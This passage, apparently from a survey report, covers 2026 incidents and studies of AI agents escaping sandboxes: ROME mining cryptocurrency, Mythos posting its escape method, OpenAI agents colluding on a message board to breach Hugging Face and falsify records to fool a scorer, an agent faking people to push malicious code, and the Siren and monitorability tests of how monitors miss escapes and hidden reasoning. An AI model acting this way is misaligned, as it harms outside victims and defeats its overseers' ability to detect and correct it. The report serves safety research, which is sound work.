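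Willison was unconvinced by Anthropic's checker when it appeared in March 2026. He argued that AI-based protection is inherently unpredictable and said he trusted fixed limits on files and networks much more. Anthropic also ranks fixed limits first, so they disagree in practice about how much freedom an AI check can justify. Anthropic is giving customers more of that freedom. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the new default for most subscribers in August and for most Claude apps from late October.

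### Leaks through permitted channels

Fixed limits have failed too, often because they permitted something they shouldn't have. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude a page of ordinary-looking instructions that included sending secret credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 trials. Anthropic concluded that its AI defences couldn't have helped, because they judge actions by what the user wants and the request had come from the user. Only a boundary that kept Claude away from the credentials, or blocked the transfer, would have worked. When staff later discussed the instructions on the company's internal chat, someone pointed out that some of its agents read the chat, so staff added a marker to the thread to help them notice if an agent picked the instructions up.

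Outside researchers found a different gap in Claude Cowork. Instructions hidden in a file could lead Claude to send a user's documents to an attacker's account through a connection that Anthropic had approved because the product needs it. The agent broke no boundary, because the connection was a legitimate channel, like the bill in Lampson's example. Anthropic had checked only where the data was going, and now also checks that the request belongs to the user's own session.

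Anthropic reports that the standard isolation software held across its products and that the flaws were in parts it had built itself. Attackers targeting other users had been testing the standard software for years. The 2017 guidelines reported flaws in such software, so one company's good record is only limited reassurance, but it does suggest checking custom-built parts first.

The sealed machine around Cowork also hid the activity inside it from the security software that many companies use to detect suspicious behavior on employees' computers. Administrators can retrieve records only afterwards. Operators who strengthen the isolation to prevent escape may therefore make suspicious activity harder to detect.

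### Mining cryptocurrency in training

A firewall, rather than an AI monitor, caught one early sign of trouble. A joint team affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, was training an agent called ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries tasks many times and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an intruder, but the alerts kept recurring with no clear pattern. When the team compared the times of the alerts with the training records, they found that the agent was responsible.

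ROME had tried to reach the internal network, diverted some of the training hardware to mining cryptocurrency and, in one case, opened a connection to an outside computer that could have allowed remote access. Its instructions didn't include any of this, and its tasks didn't require it. The story reached the press in March 2026. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that the researchers had tightened the restrictions and changed the training. They also built practice tasks with hidden temptations and added examples of an agent handling them safely.

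ROME was not exceptionally capable. It solved 57.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, and under a quarter of those in a harder test of command-line work. An agent evidently doesn't need exceptional ability to cross a boundary that is weaker than its builders assume. The episode also doesn't fit either of the motives discussed so far. ROME wasn't finishing its task, and nothing in the report suggests that it planned to escape. The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of learning to use tools, but doesn't explain what the mining was instrumental to.

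The detection is easier to interpret. An ordinary firewall, with no information about the agent's aims, flagged the traffic. The team needed several more alerts to work out what it meant, because they did not at first suspect an agent.

### Mythos and the email in the park

The better-known episode involved an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was already using internally. In a test, a simulated user told the model to try to escape from a secured computer and find a way to message the researcher in charge. Anthropic reports that the model succeeded. It gained broad internet access from a system meant to reach only a few services, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. Without being asked, the model then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites, apparently to demonstrate its success.

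The model escaped from a computer separate from the one that held its weights, and in this test it showed no ability to reach the weights or any of Anthropic's internal systems. In Sourbut's terms, it broke out but did not fully escape. Because the user had requested the escape, the episode is evidence more about the model's skill than its goals. The unrequested posts are evidence about its judgment, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea of a clever agent that leaves quietly and hides.

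During training, the model also sometimes got around network restrictions without being told to, and downloaded data that made its task easier. An automated review of several hundred thousand training records found attempts in about 0.05% of episodes and successes in about 0.01%, so about one attempt in five succeeded. The model tried half as often as the agent in the invented example, but each attempt was four times as likely to succeed, so it escaped twice as often overall. In every case Anthropic observed, the model used the access only to complete its task. Another Claude model summarised the records for the review, so the figures leave out anything that model overlooked.

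Once staff were using the model, Anthropic's monitoring also found attempts to get around restrictions, which were never subtle and often failed. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, however, early versions seemed to recognise that they had broken a rule and tried to conceal it. One had obtained the exact answer to a question by a forbidden method, and reasoned that its final answer should not be too accurate. Researchers who examined the model's internal activity in these episodes found signs of concealment even where its written reasoning was ambiguous. Monitors catch crude attempts more easily than subtle ones, so their records will understate an agent's skill at evading restrictions.

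Anthropic had tested the model for 24 hours before allowing staff to use it as an agent. The test did not reveal the most worrying behaviour, which emerged only in long sessions of real work. The company later counted a few dozen significant incidents. It changed the training in response, and says the final version is greatly improved but still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake. Anthropic gave the model only to selected customers and urged them not to use it where a reckless action could do damage that is hard to reverse.

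Containment also depended on the quality of the sandbox. Outside testers found that an early version of Mythos Preview was very good at escaping sandboxes with known flaws or configuration mistakes, but the model found no new flaw in a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* (2026) that frontier models could reliably escape some common, badly configured sandboxes when told to try.

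An agent that works inside an AI company may not need to leave it to escape human oversight. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and how well those companies monitored them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the study concluded that these agents could plausibly have launched a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people's knowledge, and that they plausibly had a motive for doing so.

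## Escapes and break-ins disclosed from July to November 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that agents under test had broken out of their sandbox and into Hugging Face. The events that led to the attack had begun in May, and some OpenAI staff had seen them. OpenAI published an account of the events, with dates, on 26 August. The same day, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research published their own account after six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the messages the agents had sent one another.

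### How the agents got out

The trouble started on 8 May, when OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible task. The task was a spreadsheet exercise that depended on files on the internet, which the agent couldn't reach. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried but failed to get online through an internal service that all the agents shared. Four days later, an agent that lacked a different file guessed that agents elsewhere might have it and left them a note on the same service. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the service as a message board. OpenAI had given them all access to the service, so they could do this without exploiting a flaw. The service was acting as a storage channel, the first kind on Lampson's 1973 list.

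By 26 May, 18 days after the first attempt, agents had found a way to reach the internet, partly by using information from the message board. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, gained administrator access to the shared service. Their traffic crashed it late on 4 July. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the flaw it had found, and started a fresh copy with an empty message board. It let the tests resume on 7 July.

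Just after midnight on 8 July, about three hours into the earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues studied, agents reached the internet again. By that evening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face* (2026), agents had also built a new message board by a different method. OpenAI had erased the messages on the first board, but the agents retained what they had learned. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of this activity during the weeks when the first board and the first route to the internet existed, and it later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems outside their task.

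### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests and meant each to work alone, but about 1,200 found the main message board. By 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its safeguards switched off.

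Impossible tasks again led agents to use the board. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

Each agent had to obtain a secret string from a target program by exploiting one particular flaw. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out the strings by a shortcut and could have submitted them for full marks. But they had read the paper that describes the test, and wrongly believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. They spent the next few days trying to find out how this scorer worked and how to fool it.

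That search led the agents to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find details of the scorer or records of earlier attempts. On 10 July, an agent posted working login details that it had found exposed on the internet. The next day, agents ran their first commands on one of Hugging Face's machines, and in under 13 hours they had administrator access across several groups of machines. They copied credentials, four private collections of code and some private data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and into a user's account at another service.

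About 700 agents took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classified about 60% as mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30% as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. The researchers had no time to check these labels in detail. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of their analysis, although agents running on it had joined the attack. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

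The message board made moderately capable agents much more dangerous, because it let them share what they learned. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Babcock and colleagues had foreseen the danger in 2016, when they required a container to keep separate experiments from communicating.

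No agent told a human what was happening. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds, and one refused to join it for that reason. But a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting people. Drexler had argued that collusion between AI systems is fragile when a single defector can expose it. Hundreds of agents colluded here and none exposed it, but the case met few of Drexler's other conditions. Nearly all the agents ran on one model, OpenAI had trained its models to work together in other settings, and the agents saw no easy way to reach a person.

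OpenAI did not stop the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### The second breach

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

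On 19 July, OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI's own systems. In one run, they escaped their container and took control of the machine running it. In a separate run, agents built on a different internal model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service. A security tool raised an alarm at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. At 17:34, an agent solved the challenge in its test. Three minutes later, people began stopping the runs.

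OpenAI says this breach played no part in the attack on Hugging Face and didn't affect customers' data. But it led investigators to the attack's source. While following up the alarm, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July the two companies connected their cases.

### The box, the monitor or the response?

The box failed. Agents found flaws in the shared service that were unknown to its developer, and they found others after OpenAI repaired one. The separate sandboxes gave less protection than they seemed to, because every agent could reach the same service.

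The monitoring was weak but not absent. OpenAI already had AI monitors that read agents' visible reasoning, but it had used them mainly on its staff's coding agents and not on research runs like these. Ordinary security tools and alert employees still produced several warnings:

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | OpenAI reports no action at the time |
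| 27 June | A security alert, which they traced to agents using the board to move through the network | Let the test continue |
| 5 July | A crashed service, with an administrator account that agents had created | Rebuilt the service and let tests resume two days later |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* singled out this timeline as the interesting part of OpenAI's account. Forty days passed between the first sighting and the first repair. Even a perfect monitor can't prevent a breach if nobody acts on its alarms. The response was the clearest failure because it was the only stage at which people already had the information they needed.

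Part of the reason is that, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incidents were still unaware in early July of the board and of what the agents' communication meant. They treated the matter as a repairable server fault, although it was also a tendency of the model. Commercial pressure may have contributed. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told executives months earlier that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. According to the employees, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

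OpenAI says that the reasoning monitor it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. It also reports that the AI reviewer from its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. Both claims are plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI tested these monitors on an attack it already understood, and it does not report how often they raise false alarms. An earlier alert also might not have led OpenAI to stop the agents, since the company had let a test continue after the alert of 27 June.

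A new rule for responders may therefore matter more than the new monitor. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In June, the test went on unless somebody decided to stop it. The new default is safer but needs an accurate monitor. The hypothetical monitor in the first worked example raised 2,000 false alarms per 10,000 runs, and checking them would take 1,000 hours at half an hour each.

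### Tests that were already open

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. The models' instructions described the tests as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests had left the machines online, so the models did not have to break out to reach the internet.

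In the first case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get into the company's database. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped after identifying the target as real. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems after it couldn't abort its task. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

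Nobody was watching these tests in real time, and the two victims that Anthropic reached first hadn't noticed anything. Only the public library's automatic checks reacted quickly, removing the malicious software after about an hour without anyone knowing that an AI had put it there.

In July, Anthropic described the cases as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe everything was simulated. After further study, Anthropic (2026) concluded in September that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

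Anthropic also tried its monitors on the three main cases. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably, and the checker from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three cases. However, a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated and nobody could be harmed. This is a serious weakness in the kind of monitor OpenAI now relies on. Reading an agent's reasoning works well if the agent writes that it is cheating, but may work badly if the agent has convinced itself that it is doing nothing wrong. Anthropic had withheld the agent's explanations from its auto mode checker to prevent this kind of persuasion.

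The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents outside access so that they could download what they needed. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions occurred in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs and 1 of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs, but the runs weren't independent, since later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left for them. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

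The institute had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on 28 July, up to three days after the first of these actions. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour. They had no better technical warning than OpenAI received in June, but they responded far faster. The institute credits human vigilance, not a technical barrier, with preventing the worst outcomes.

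Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* mentions a further case at Meta, where a test error gave a model internet access and the model then exploited a flaw at another company.

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objected in August to treating all these cases alike, because OpenAI's agents had found a way out, Anthropic and Meta had left one open by accident, and the institute had opened one deliberately. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," Martin told Scientific American. The table largely supports this judgement:

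| Case | Box | Who was watching | Who noticed | Time until action | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to early July | Broken | General security tools | Staff in late May, a security tool in June | 40 days after the first sighting | Agents took over an internal service and crashed it |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 8 to 13 July | Broken | General security tools | Hugging Face | 12 days from renewed internet access to OpenAI's first containment | Theft of code, credentials and private data |
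| OpenAI's own systems, 19 July | Broken | General security tools | A security tool | About 5.5 hours after the alarm | Agents read 956 secrets |
| Anthropic, three cases | Open by mistake | Nobody in real time | Anthropic, in a later review | About three months for the earliest | Break-ins at three organisations, 15 systems infected |
| Anthropic, fourth case | Open by mistake | Nobody in real time | Anthropic, in a later review | About seven months | Break-ins at outside organisations |
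| UK AI Security Institute | Open on purpose | General security monitoring | The institute's security team | Within an hour of the alarm | None found |
| Meta | Open by mistake | Nobody, by Martin's account | — | — | Break-in at another company |

Martin spoke before OpenAI disclosed the warnings from May and June. Given those warnings, the lack of monitors explains the Anthropic cases well but the OpenAI case only partly, because OpenAI's staff had enough warning in June to stop the test. Better monitoring would have warned them sooner and more clearly.

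### Agents that hid from the scorer

Most of the agents in these cases did not behave as Yudkowsky predicted in 2021, when he said that an early system able to escape would usually stay quiet until it was nearly sure of success. OpenAI's agents tried to get out as soon as a task seemed to require it, overloaded the service they depended on, and discussed their progress on a board that their operators could read. The institute's agent argued with a maintainer in public. Hundreds of agents got out and then attracted attention, which Yudkowsky had thought would take a miracle. Taylor's description of hacking skill without matching judgment fits them much better, especially since OpenAI's agents attacked a company to help them cheat on a test they could already have passed.

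The agents that Wijk and colleagues studied rarely wrote about hiding from people, but they did hide from the scorer, which they thought would decide their marks. At least 20% of the agents showed an interest in falsifying the record of their work, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The falsified entries that the researchers found were small trials. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage. The agents also often planned ways around automated security checks that blocked them.

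OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. This is hard to reconcile with the falsified entries in the transcripts it gave to Wijk and colleagues, although the agents' preparations for falsifying them were also visible in those transcripts. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 25 earlier cases involving both overreach and deception, but none in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence. As far as anyone has found, the July agents didn't manage to erase evidence either, but dozens wrote false entries into the record.

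The agents hid their actions but made no comparable effort to disguise their reasoning. By Yudkowsky's account of how hiding develops, they had not yet learned to hide their thoughts. For now, this favours monitors that read reasoning. But the agents hid from whatever they believed was grading them, so a company that graded agents by a monitor's verdict might teach them to hide from the monitor too.

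None of these cases began with a manipulated researcher, which the 2022 boxing proposal had described as the most likely way out. Only the institute's agent made a sustained attempt to manipulate people, and its targets were outsiders. At OpenAI, an agent asked on the message board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another agent, which was taking part in a mass break-in at the time, vetoed the idea as social engineering.

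Yudkowsky was more accurate about the operators. He expected people who saw an AI openly plotting to find some reason to carry on, and the operators did so on 27 June. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot and adds that it might be the last. The record can't show whether another agent was already waiting for a better moment, because it contains only the agents that acted. Anthropic began its search of 481 million transcripts by looking for signs of internet access, which a waiting agent would not have left.

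## Tests of how often agents leave and what monitors see, October to December 2026

The incidents of 2026 show what some agents did when they found a way out, but they can't show how often agents ignore one, because an agent that stays inside leaves little trace. To measure that, researchers have to create openings themselves and count how often agents use them.

### Siren

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Siren, Anthropic's test of how often agents leave their sandboxes. Anthropic gave Claude models routine tasks in sandboxes it had deliberately weakened. Outside was something that would help them finish, which could be a file, a login credential or an imitation of an internet service. Nobody told the models to leave or said they were allowed to.

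Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports that Anthropic built 26 weakened sandboxes. It combined them with different tasks and pressures, such as deadlines or warnings about the consequences of failure, to make more than 1,700 scenarios. These were fixed so that every model faced the same ones. The Chinese technology journalist 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, adds that the weak sandboxes ran inside a hardened outer one to protect real systems. The outer sandbox partly answers the 2016 complaint that developers can't know a test is safe until they know what the system will do in it.

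Siren distinguishes three outcomes. The first is reaching outside, which means accessing, or trying to access, anything beyond the sandbox. The second is using what the model finds there. The third is misaligned use, which Anthropic counts only if no reasonable reading of the task allowed the use. For example, an agent that lists the contents of an outside folder has reached outside, and one that copies a setting from the folder has used what it found. If an agent logged in to another system with a credential nobody gave it, that would probably count as misaligned use.

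Anthropic tested six models without the safeguards that its products include. The four newest, Claude Mythos 5.2 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 5.5, reached outside in 21 to 32% of scenarios and misused what they found in 0.6 to 1.6%. So when one of these four reached outside, misuse followed in roughly 2 to 8% of cases. The overall rate of misuse was higher for the two older models, at 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. Faisal also describes a separate escape test with more than 1,800 scenarios, in which Mythos 5 used outside material 39% of the time and Mythos 5.2 did so 3.1% of the time.

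The drop is too large to be chance, though 1,700 scenarios built from 26 sandboxes provide less evidence than 1,700 unrelated ones would. Anthropic hasn't fully established what caused the drop. According to 杨, its researchers think training examples and practice tasks about respecting boundaries may have helped.

### How the instructions changed the result

Anthropic then varied the instructions and the tools it gave the models:

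| Change | Effect on how often models reached outside |
|---|---|
| Removing deadlines and warnings about cost | At most 6 percentage points |
| Removing text that gave the model wide powers on its machine, or asked for a thorough search and a list of the places checked | Down 23 to 26 points in five of the six models |
| Adding a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox | Down 7 to 33 points |
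| Naming the type of sandbox and stating six rules about its boundary | Down 68 to 96% from each model's own starting rate |
| Stating the rules, adding the reporting tool and switching on the action checker | Between 0 and 3.7% of scenarios remained |

Pressure had surprisingly little effect. Broad permissions and orders to search thoroughly had much more, so in many cases the models were probably following their instructions further than anyone intended. This is a good reason to count reaching outside separately from misuse. The chance that an agent will try to leave also depends partly on how operators describe the job.

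One of the six rules told the model to stop and say so if the task needed something it hadn't received. The reporting tool also gave it an alternative to exploiting a weakness or abandoning the task. In the January case that Anthropic found in its records, a model attacked real systems after it couldn't abort its task, so an easy way to stop, which takes almost no effort to provide, may prevent some of the worst behaviour.

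With the rules in place, the four newest models reached outside in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, a reduction of roughly 90% or more. The smaller reductions must therefore have come from Mythos 5 or 5.1, and Mythos 5 also misused outside material the most. Stated rules seem to work best on models that already behaved fairly well. They would do little to restrain an agent that understood the boundary and had decided to cross it.

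Faisal concludes that clear rules "do more than any wall". Siren can't show this, because Anthropic weakened all the walls before the test. Anthropic says the measures are no substitute for setting up a sandbox correctly and fixing its flaws.

### The action checker

Anthropic also used Siren to test and tune auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails*, reports that auto mode blocked 96 to 100% of the cases of misaligned use when Anthropic replayed them offline. In an earlier Anthropic test, auto mode had let through about one in six actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

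The new result is much better, but it comes from a different test. The checker had missed cases such as an agent reading too much into a request to tidy up. Taking a credential from outside a sandbox is more clearly out of bounds. A checker tuned on a set of scenarios is also likely to do well on similar ones, and real work will include cases unlike those in either test.

An offline replay also leaves out how the agent responds to being blocked, which in the product is to try another way. If each attempt has an independent 4% chance of getting past the checker, five attempts have an 18% chance of at least one getting through. Halting the run after repeated refusals limits this risk. The catch rate also doesn't measure how much legitimate work the checker blocks, which determines whether people will leave it switched on.

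With the rules, the reporting tool and the checker in place, five of the six models had no cases of misaligned use, and Mythos 5 had a rate of 0.1%. If the scenarios were independent, a model with no cases in 1,700 of them could, at 95% confidence, have a true rate as high as about 0.18%, or 18 cases in 10,000 equally tempting scenarios. The scenarios share sandboxes, so the real uncertainty is larger.

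### From a tempting scenario to ordinary work

Anthropic warns that Siren's rates don't predict the rates in real use. Every Siren scenario contains a hole in the sandbox and a reason to go through it, whereas most real tasks presumably contain neither. If one real task in 1,000 contains both, and a model goes through the hole in 1% of those, that is one case of misuse in 100,000 tasks, or 100 in ten million. Nobody has a good estimate of how many real tasks contain both, and the number varies with how carefully each operator builds the sandbox.

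The temptations may still be realistic. The commentary *When an agent can escape* (claudenews, 2026) notes that a missing credential, a task that leads nowhere and a convenient object nearby are familiar conditions for working agents. It also reports Anthropic's caution that the newer models may behave better partly because they suspect they are being tested.

Suspecting a test would make a model look safer than it is. For example, if a model suspects a test in 80% of scenarios, always behaves well in those, and misuses outside material in 1% of all scenarios, it misuses material in 5% of the scenarios where it suspects nothing. But for suspicion to explain the whole improvement, a recent model that scores 1.6% or less and shares Mythos 5's underlying tendency would have to suspect a test, and behave well because of it, in at least 94% of scenarios. That seems unlikely, so better judgment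 probably accounts for part of the drop.

The problem may grow, because Anthropic now runs Siren on new models before release. If developers train models on similar scenarios until they pass, a good score will become weaker evidence of how a model will behave in an unfamiliar sandbox.

### Agents told to escape past a monitor

Siren tests whether a model will leave when nobody has asked it to. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute published results on whether a model that tries to leave can do so without a monitor noticing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. The institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what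 it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes an experiment in which the institute had models try to escape simulated sandboxes. A monitor examined their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for models tested earlier. A newer model code-named DERWENT, whose developer the institute didn't disclose, did so in 32%. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

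The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to take part. Across all runs, it got out unnoticed about 16% of the time. The test used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the refusals came from the model's own training. They are some evidence of its inclinations, but the 45% is a better guide to how often it would get out unnoticed if those inclinations changed.

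The figure also combines skill at getting out with skill at avoiding notice. The monitor missed 45% of escapes if every attempt got out, but 90% if only half did. An older model could have scored under 15% because the monitor was good at catching it or because it seldom got out at all. The result therefore shows that this box, including its monitor, was weaker against newer models, but not how much of the difference was due to the monitor.

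Siren found that Mythos 5.2 misused outside material in fewer than 2% of tempting scenarios. The institute found that the same model could often leave a weak sandbox unnoticed when it tried. Together, these findings mean that safety in a weak sandbox depends more on the agent's willingness to stay inside and less on the sandbox itself. That is a problem for anyone who wanted a sandbox because they were unsure of the agent's aims.

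### Reasoning that a model doesn't write down

A monitor can do better if it also reads the agent's visible reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical practice to have one frontier agent review another's actions and reasoning. OpenAI's July records had made this look promising, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. The method will keep working only if models need to write out their plans and do so honestly.

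The institute tested the first condition with mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed problems of about 6 minutes. A model that can do that much mathematics silently may also be able to work out a short plan silently, and a monitor would have nothing to read until the model acted. Planning to leave a sandbox is different from solving a mathematics problem, though, because it involves trying things and reacting to what happens.

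In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied two stand-ins for the monitorability of a model's visible reasoning, or "chain of thought". These were how well a model reasons without writing and how well it can control what it writes. Reasoning without writing improved as base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, got better at predicting text. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved it.

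Researchers measure skill at prediction by perplexity. If a model gives the correct next pieces of text probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Developers try to lower perplexity because a lower figure generally means a more capable model. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the LessWrong writer draganover collects evidence that lower perplexity goes with more silent reasoning, and asks all the leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done. If the relationship holds, ordinary progress makes a model's reasoning less visible, and a developer can't avoid this just by being careful about what it trains the model to write.

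The same post cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly, which allows more computation before the model produces each word. This might explain part of the jump from 6 to 40 minutes, but one jump in one model is weak evidence for that explanation.

The other ability is controlling what the reasoning contains. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models were poor at this. By December, the institute found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, although they still struggled to keep it out over tens of thousands of words. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this control.

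The more a model writes, the more likely it is to let a forbidden subject slip in. If the chance of a slip is 5% in each thousand words, the model will get through 30,000 words without one only 21% of the time. An agent that works for days on a difficult escape would probably write a lot, and the institute's action monitor was also best at catching complex escapes. Both ways of monitoring are therefore weakest against short, simple escapes from badly built sandboxes, which operators can prevent by repairing the sandbox.

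Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect proxies. A model that can reason silently may still write its plans down, and one that can censor its reasoning on request may never do so unasked. The institute also tested models with explicit instructions to leave things out, and it gave no figures for how often models do so unprompted in ordinary use. It found that models sometimes behaved differently when monitored. It still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

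### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Developers can also make reasoning less honest by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) described a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

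Anyone who judged the run by what the model wrote would have seen a large improvement. A monitor that recognised shortcuts only when the model mentioned them would have missed about one in nine before the penalty and more than one in three afterwards. Yudkowsky warned of this effect in *AGI Ruin* in 2022. Google cited the case to illustrate why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

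A better monitor would have helped only partly, because some of the evidence had disappeared before any monitor could read it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions, in sequence, that must all hold for monitoring a model's reasoning to work, and proposes that developers track an indicator for each. One condition is that the monitor catches the harm, which it may fail to do if it is weak, colludes with the model or falls for an attempt to evade it. When several indicators show trouble, the earliest condition that failed is where monitoring first broke down. In Google's run, the trouble started with the reasoning itself.

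Training may also be able to restore what it has damaged. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output:

I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

Here R is the reasoning, Y is the output and H is uncertainty in bits. If an answer is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If reading the reasoning lets someone predict which it is with 90% accuracy, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning has removed about 0.53 bits.

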